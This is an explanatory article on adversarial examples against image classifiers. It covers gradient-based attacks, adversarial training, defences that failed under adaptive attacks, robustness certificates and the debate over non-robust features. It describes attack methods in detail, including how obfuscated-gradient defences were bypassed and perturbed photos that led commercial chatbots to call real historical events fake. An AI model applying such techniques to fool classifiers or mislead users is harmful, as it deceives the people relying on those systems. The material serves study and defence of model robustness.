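# Adversarial examples, non-robust features and whether certified robustness can be required of AI products

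## Adversarial examples and what a robustness certificate states

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) switches to a different category. One leading explanation is that neural networks rely on patterns that predict the category but that tiny changes can reverse.

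Some research on this problem aims to produce certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change to the input below a stated size can alter a given prediction. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or credit scoring, to make them resilient against attempts to manipulate their outputs, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. People disagree about whether makers can reasonably be expected to supply certificates. Accidental changes in the data, for instance after a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, are a separate problem with its own literature.

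Two groups found the effect independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by working out the additions on a substitute built from 100 sample files.

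Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image network output a label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier was still right about half the time. The chosen changes also worked on other networks. When the researchers slightly enlarged the changes computed for one network, a second network trained on entirely different images misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

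This is still true of commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available image models to compute small changes to pictures, then showed the altered pictures to chatbots whose internals they could not inspect. Given altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events, Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

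### How large is a small change?

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker is assumed able to make. In the PDF case, the attacker could add keywords, up to a fixed limit. For images, the threat model nearly always allows any change of size at most ε, where ε is called the radius. Most researchers also assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, which they call the white-box setting.

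There are two standard ways to measure the size of a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the individual input values. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ radius of ε therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by the full ε at once, whereas an ℓ2 radius limits the combined change, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in one.

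Radii are easier to judge in grey levels, the 256 steps of brightness (0 to 255) that an ordinary image file can store for each colour of each pixel. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight grey levels. For ℓ2, the size of the image matters. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for photographs, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 spread evenly over them is 0.5/388, or about 0.0013 per value. This is about a third of a grey level, which is too small a step for an ordinary file to store. An attacker who had to save the picture could instead shift about 16,000 of the values, roughly a ninth, by one grey level each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.

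The same ℓ2 radius allows a larger change per value when it is spread evenly over a smaller image, so radii are comparable only between images of the same size. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten categories, measure 32 × 32 pixels and have 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels.

### An attack and a proof in one calculation

A linear classifier is simple enough to show both sides of the subject at once. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Suppose the total is positive and the attacker may move each value by at most ε. The best attack lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The total then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. It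 reaches zero, and the prediction is about to flip, when ε equals

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

No other change within the limit can lower the total by more than ε‖w‖₁, so |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ is also a certificate that no smaller attack exists. If ℓ2 measures the change, the best attack moves x straight along w, and the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

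Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the total. If the input has n values and the weights have average size m, the attack moves the total by εmn, which grows with n even though the limit ε on each value stays fixed. Suppose again that the image has 150,528 values, with every weight of size 0.001 and a total of 1. The distance to the boundary is then 1/150.5, or about 1.7 grey levels per value. Random noise of that size, with the sign for each value chosen by coin toss, would typically move the total by only 0.0026, because nearly all of the small changes cancel. The attack is about 388 times as effective because all its changes move the total in the same direction.

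Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, the error rate rose to 99%.

### Attacks that follow the gradient, and training against them

Neural networks have no exact formula for the worst-case perturbation, but the gradient is a good local substitute. Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient of a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attacker instead computes the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the output worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. The usual attack today, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the radius and takes many smaller steps, often hundreds, pulling the result back whenever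 it leaves the radius. One step finds the worst case for a linear model, but a network's loss has many separate peaks, and the attack climbs one of them without establishing whether another is higher.

Adversarial training uses these attacks to build a sturdier network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

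min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, S for the threat model, and L for the loss on the changed input x + δ when the correct label is y. The attacker chooses δ from S to maximize the loss, which is the inner problem, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the resulting loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. If anyone could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would be a guarantee. Projected gradient descent only approximates the solution, so training reduces a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*. To look for higher maxima, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and they found that the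 final losses were tightly bunched. This is decent evidence that gradient methods were not missing much on those networks, though Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

### Why surviving attacks proves little

Two percentages usually describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far. The second figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can lower it but never raise it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an imbalance in which an attacker needs to find only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

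The PDF study contains an early example. Neural networks at first looked much safer than the linear detector because their output was so flat in places that the attack had no gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made the malicious files look more like legitimate ones, the attack could make progress again, which showed that the networks had been hard to search rather than robust.

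Athalye and colleagues found the same mistake in seven of nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker. The seven worked by spoiling the gradient. Some inserted a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The ways around this were fairly simple. For example, where a defence cleaned up the image before classifying it, the researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiling the gradient, and its claims held up. The study excluded two further defences that came with proofs.

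The obvious remedy was for defenders to test against attacks designed for their own defence, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, using only known techniques. The defences had been published at leading conferences, and almost all of the thirteen teams had made an honest attempt to break their own work. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole literature, and some of the defended models kept part of their robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

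Standardised tests can still overstate a defence's robustness. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, became the usual benchmark after 2020. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that gives each real category a dummy twin and counts an answer of "dummy cat" as "cat". AutoAttack pushes an image away from its true category, but the nearest alternative is the dummy twin, which still counts as correct. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the defence scored 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that pushed images away from both the true category and its twin reduced this to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the defence at the higher figure, but this is a loose use of the word, because AutoAttack had missed attacks that existed.

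### What a certificate proves

In the strict sense, a certificate is a proof that the prediction for one particular input cannot change within a stated radius. No later attack within the same threat model can overturn it. The proof can come from examining the trained network directly, using a limit built into the network's design, or taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. With voting, the proof holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

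A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a scan "healthy" when the patient has a tumour, a certificate proves that the network will also label every slightly altered version of the scan "healthy". A program that labelled every scan "healthy" would earn a certificate of unlimited radius each time. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a model's prediction is both correct and certified at a stated radius.

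Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, 550 of these withstand every attack anyone has tried, and 400 of those 550 are proven robust. Clean accuracy is then 90%, empirical robust accuracy 55% and certified accuracy 40%. True robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because nobody has found either an attack or a proof for the other 150 of the 550 images.

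That gap can be wide, because a proof may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took an early step towards a certificate by calculating, for each layer of a well-known image network, an upper bound on how much the layer could magnify a change in its input. The product of these bounds is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. A small product would rule out adversarial examples, but the product of their eight bounds is roughly 790,000. Even if the winning category had a comfortable lead of 10 points, this would certify an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.00001. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful, and it leaves open how robust the network is, since the true magnification may be far below it.

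Brau and colleagues conclude that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier can be easy to fool but is simple to certify, because one line of arithmetic gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The designers of the linear PDF detector could have computed that distance exactly for every malicious file in the test, and for nearly all of them it would have been ten added keywords or fewer.

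## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

A linear classifier fails against small attacks because many tiny changes to its input add up, but this does not explain why ordinary training produces weights with that weakness, or why networks trained on different pictures share it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced both facts to the data. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy alone, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to see. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with an equally faint change. On this account, a network that misreads an adversarial example is still doing what it was trained to do. It responds to a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but that the attacker has changed to indicate the wrong label. Earlier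 work had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of input values or by chance quirks of the training set.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues set out the idea for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry the animal in a picture is, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

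E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to point the right way. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still tends to do so after the worst change in the threat model Δ:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The attacker chooses δ separately for each input. For a useful non-robust feature, the average is clearly above zero on unchanged data and negative under attack. Because the definition includes Δ, the same feature can be robust at one radius and non-robust at a larger one.

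For linear features there is an exact formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived. Let f(x) = a·x / s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. The average under attack is then

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε‖a‖* / s

where ‖a‖* is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. A linear feature is therefore fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the data vary along them. Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. None of these directions was useful and non-robust by itself, since the ones that capture fine detail were both fragile and poor predictors. He could build useful non-robust features by combining directions, for instance by adding many of the fragile ones together.

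### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described an artificial distribution that makes the effect of this adding-up easy to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Then d weak values follow, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label. For example, d could be 10,000 and the mean 0.03y.

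A single weak value has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak values also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time and is a better predictor than x₁.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak value. This moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with each weak value's standard deviation of 1. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, because that would take a shift of more than 1. As defined above, the usefulness of the average (once rescaled to variance 1) is 0.95 on unchanged data and −0.95 under attack, while the usefulness of x₁ is 0.90 and 0.84. Training for accuracy alone favours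 the average because it is more accurate than x₁ on unchanged data.

No classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy on unchanged data and accuracy on attacked data. On unchanged data, the weak values always lean towards the true label. The attack makes them lean the other way, so that they follow exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Some inputs have x₁ = +1 but weak values that lean towards −1. In unchanged data, the label of these inputs is −1 and x₁ is wrong, which happens with probability (1−p)/2. In attacked data, their label is +1 and x₁ is right, which happens with probability p/2. A classifier that answers "+1" for these inputs is therefore wrong on the unchanged data and right on the attacked data.

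The same exchange holds for every other combination, so each correct answer under attack corresponds to an error on unchanged data, and only the frequencies differ. Inputs on which x₁ and the weak values disagree are p/(1−p) times as common under attack. Inputs on which they agree are (1−p)/p times as common, which is a smaller factor when p is above one half. A classifier with accuracy of at least 1−δ on unchanged data makes errors on at most a share δ of it, so its robust accuracy is at most

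δ·p / (1−p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. Using x₁ alone gives 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is the most the bound allows. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. However, the bound is specific to this distribution and need not hold for real images.

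Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method determines which of these features a linear classifier uses. When the weak values are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 4/√d), a standard training objective gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. The adversarial version of the same objective puts no weight on the weak values. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. When they used ordinary training on only a few of the best-correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For this simple task, they could get robustness by changing only the data.

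### Removing non-robust features from a training set

Ilyas and colleagues tried the same thing with deep networks. Nobody can list and sort a deep network's features one by one, so they used a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, to sort them. They treated the inputs to the network's final linear classifier as its features. For each training picture x, they chose another training picture at random, altered it in 1,000 small steps until its features in the robust network were close to those of x, and gave it the label of x.

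Because the starting picture is random, anything left over from it is unrelated to the new label, so the label should correlate only with features that the robust network uses. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures with standard training and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's features.

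| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Pictures built from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures built from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

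Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the data contained mainly robust features. The control experiment rules out the way the dataset was constructed as the cause. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights.

The robustness is still well below what adversarial training achieves, and the figures are only upper bounds. The researchers tried stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, but accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. They attribute the shortfall partly to the difference between the altered pictures and real ones. At radius 0.25, a network trained on a variant of the robust dataset scored 62.49% on new pictures altered in the same way, but only 48.27% on real ones.

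### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

While this experiment removes non-robust features, a second one keeps them and makes all other features useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, used projected gradient descent to change each training picture slightly so that the network classified it as some target category t, and labelled the changed picture t. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels, such as a picture of a bird labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on the original test set, with unchanged pictures and true labels.

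They chose the target category t in two ways. Random relabelling gave each picture a random target, so what a person sees in the picture had almost no connection with its label. Fixed relabelling moved every category to the next one in the list, so birds became "cats" and cats became "deer". Fixed relabelling is a much harsher test because the visible content now perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would call real birds cats and get almost every real picture wrong.

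The researchers used CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and Restricted ImageNet at a radius of 3. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. A perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about two grey levels.

| Training set | Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on the Restricted ImageNet test set |
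|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, because 118 of the 203 original categories are kinds of dog. But neither relabelled training set favours that answer, since random relabelling spreads the labels evenly and fixed relabelling gives the dog pictures a different label.

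The networks must have learned something from the small changes that also holds for real pictures. It also held on a separately collected set of CIFAR-10-style pictures, where accuracy was 55% under random relabelling and 44% under fixed relabelling. When an adversarially trained network computed the changes instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% under random relabelling and 5.8% under fixed relabelling. In the fixed case, the new network had learned from the visible content and gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test pictures, compared with 16.2% in the main experiment.

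Random relabelling is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence because the small perturbations may also carry faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports that these traces can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy.

Fixed relabelling also deals with a gap in the definitions. Goh pointed out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust. In the artificial distribution, adding twenty times the average of 10,000 values of pure noise to x₁ gives a mixture with a usefulness of 0.88, all of it owed to x₁, yet changes of 0.06 to each value bring this down to −0.35. Ilyas and colleagues replied that if attackers exploited only features of this kind, the attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained under fixed relabelling would connect the useful part with the wrong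 label and fail on real pictures. The network did not fail, so attackers must be reversing some features that are themselves predictive. Goh accepted that the experiment separates the two cases and left finding a definition that does so as an open problem.

The result now has some theoretical support. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, the perturbations contain enough information about the categories for a network to learn from them.

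### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues used a mathematical model to explain why real patterns in data can be fragile. In their model, vulnerability is a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the norm people chose to measure changes. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. In effect, it measures each change in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction, so a small change along a narrow direction can have a large effect. The limit on the attacker's changes, however, is their ordinary ℓ2 length, which treats all directions alike.

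For example, suppose the data have standard deviation 1 in a wide direction and 0.1 in a narrow one, with μ = (2, 0.2). The class centre is two standard deviations from zero in each direction, so either one alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best classifier uses both, with weights of 2 and 20, and reaches 99.8%. The large weight on the narrow direction puts the decision boundary within 0.4 of the class centre, so accuracy falls to 23% against an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A classifier that used only the wide direction would still have 93% accuracy against the same attacker. The narrow direction is a useful feature, but it is non-robust because people measure changes by their ordinary length.

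The researchers proved a general version for an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the change. The attack adds to the loss an amount

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, I is the identity matrix and d is the number of input values. A direction with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1, which grows without limit as s falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions and the two measures of distance agree.

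Adversarial training in this model keeps the true centre μ but learns a distorted covariance. A direction with true variance s receives the variance

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the attacker's radius grows. In the two-direction case, setting 1/λ to 0.1 raises the variance of the narrow direction from 0.01 to about 0.14, while that of the wide direction goes only from 1 to about 1.19. The weights become roughly 1.7 and 1.5, clean accuracy falls to 98.5% and accuracy at radius 0.5 rises to 93%. The classifier has become less sensitive to the narrow direction even though that direction still predicts the label.

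Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of robust networks highlight parts of a picture that make sense to people, while those of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. The two-direction case bears on this observation, because the ordinary classifier's gradient points 79 degrees away from the line joining the two class centres and the robust classifier's only 35 degrees away. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because nothing in the data marks the features people cannot see as less legitimate than the rest. Explanations that make sense to people would then misrepresent a network that relies on such features. Real pictures do not follow two normal distributions, and the model does not make a loss of accuracy inevitable. The same study gives an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary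 training does not find it.

### Why one attack works on many networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks carry over between networks trained on different images. This makes more sense if an adversarial example reverses a pattern in the data that both networks have learned than if it is an accident of one network's weights. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can fool any classifier that relies on the average of the weakly predictive values by moving every such value away from the label, without looking at the classifier.

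Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-relabelling dataset, which carries the non-robust features of one particular network. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on the original test set were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by attacks made against that network. The same pattern appeared when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen category. Five architectures are a small sample, and similar networks might learn from each other's data and be vulnerable to each other's attacks for some other reason. The result is still some evidence, because the prediction was specific and could have failed.

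Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed another kind of adversarial example, which does not transfer between networks and does not teach a new network anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues had never held that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, and they took the result as support for their account of transfer because transferability and usefulness for training disappeared together. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures how much an attack relies on features of the data by how well it transfers to networks of the same design with different random starting weights. The study attributes other attacks to a separate weakness, places where the loss changes very sharply. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), even attacks that exploit features hardly transfer between networks that learned by different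 methods, for example from labels and from comparing unlabelled pictures.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports, from a large set of models, that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones, and transfer best to other adversarially trained networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise describes strong transfer among robust classifiers and weak transfer among ordinary ones, even with plain projected gradient descent. If attacks transferred only because networks share non-robust features, adversarial training ought to weaken transfer. Both studies attribute the stronger transfer to robust training, which pushes different networks towards sensitivity to the same things. That fits the idea that shared features cause transfer, but the shared features need not be the faint, invisible ones. Easy transfer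 alone is therefore poor evidence that an attack exploits non-robust features.

### Medical scans

Most of this work used everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-relabelling experiment on five medical datasets: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels and changed each pixel value by up to four grey levels. They then trained a new network on the changed and relabelled images, which would look to a radiologist like ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses.

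All five networks did well above chance on the original test images. Accuracy, averaged over the categories so that common ones did not dominate, was 59.24% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the targets were random, faint robust cues may account for part of this accuracy, as in the experiment on photographs. The pattern was similar when the researchers doubled the radius.

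They also trained networks adversarially, to see how well robust features do without much help from the others. Accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, and on the retinal scans from 82.90% to 72.60%. Under attack, the robust networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, depending on the dataset, whereas ordinary networks kept almost none. The robust networks also handled accidental damage such as blur, noise and changes of contrast better on every dataset except the chest X-rays. On damaged retinal scans they scored 60.90%, compared with 27.72% for ordinary networks. So the invisible patterns add several percentage points of diagnostic accuracy when new scans look like the training scans, but they can reduce accuracy when the image quality changes. The damage was artificial, however, and the ordinary networks had no training on damaged images. Such training might have narrowed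 the gap. It is also unclear whether networks working on full-size scans would depend on such patterns as much.

### Photographs that mislead without an attacker

Usefulness is an average over the data, so a useful feature can still indicate the wrong class on individual examples. In the artificial distribution, the average of the weak values is wrong 0.13% of the time even without an attacker, and in most of those cases x₁ is right. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in real photographs by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unaltered pictures of the ImageNet validation set. With one common architecture, only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 pictures (10%), as expected if non-robust features usually help. Only the robust network was right on 2,140 pictures (4.3%), and this share ranged from about 3% to 5%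 across 17 pairs of networks.

Zhang and colleagues call the second group jammed, because they believe that fine, non-robust detail drowns out the visible content. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of the jammed pictures right. Any disturbance might have produced some recovery, since the network's score on this group was zero by construction. But with the same filter, the network misclassified about 15% of the pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so the filter did not simply make pictures easier. It would also help to know how often two ordinary networks disagree in this way, because any two classifiers make some different mistakes.

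The misleading detail did not work independently of the picture it came from. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail from a picture where it misled the network onto another picture, the wrong answer carried over only 0.17% of the time. Cropping 2% from the edges, which a viewer would hardly notice, stopped the detail from misleading the network in 738 of the 2,140 affected pictures, although 873 others became affected. Different architectures were also misled on largely different pictures, with an overlap usually below 15% of the combined set. Non-robust features may come from the data, but which pictures they cause a network to get wrong depends heavily on the network that has learned them.

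## Rival explanations and the tests that separate them

If adversarial examples reverse real patterns in the data, even a flawlessly trained network will have them as long as it uses those patterns. Better engineering might remove them without giving up anything useful if they instead come from flaws in the network or from the way it was trained.

Much of this argument began in August 2019, when the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies from the team. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran had both doubted the relabelling result, but each reproduced it with his own code. Most of the later disagreement has been about what the result means.

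### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran made his non-transferring attacks by changing the objective of projected gradient descent. Each step pushed a picture towards the target category for one network while keeping it in its true category for ten other networks trained from different random starting weights. He then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with ordinary attacks and with his own.

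| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Relabelling: accuracy on true labels | Relabelling: agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 radius 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

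Networks trained on the non-transferring attacks learned the visible content of the pictures and almost nothing else. A network trained on ordinary ℓ∞ attacks also followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is therefore not universal.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile pattern in it. Every picture is all white or all black (pixel values near +1 or −1) with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell white from black under any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these pictures was still robust after one pass through the data. But after it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture. It became fragile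 because fitting the wrong labels required its output to change very steeply. In this case the vulnerability comes from training, and stopping earlier prevents it.

The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted all of this but maintained in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that fixing bugs would not be enough. They also held the data partly responsible, because ordinary training on their robust dataset produces fairly robust networks. This means that no standard ingredient, such as the architecture or the optimiser, can cause vulnerability on every dataset.

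### Leakage from the original network

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, which gave 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the real test set. He also used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on the clothing with these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

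Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, so the second network partly copies the first, which researchers call distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the copied information must consist of features that work on real pictures, since their experiment succeeded across different architectures. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A network that learns this association from the wrong label will classify some real frogs correctly.

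The non-transferring attacks are evidence against leakage as a complete explanation, because their labels also match the first network's outputs, yet a second network learns nothing from them about the real categories. Leakage describes how the information reaches the second network, but not why it is useful there.

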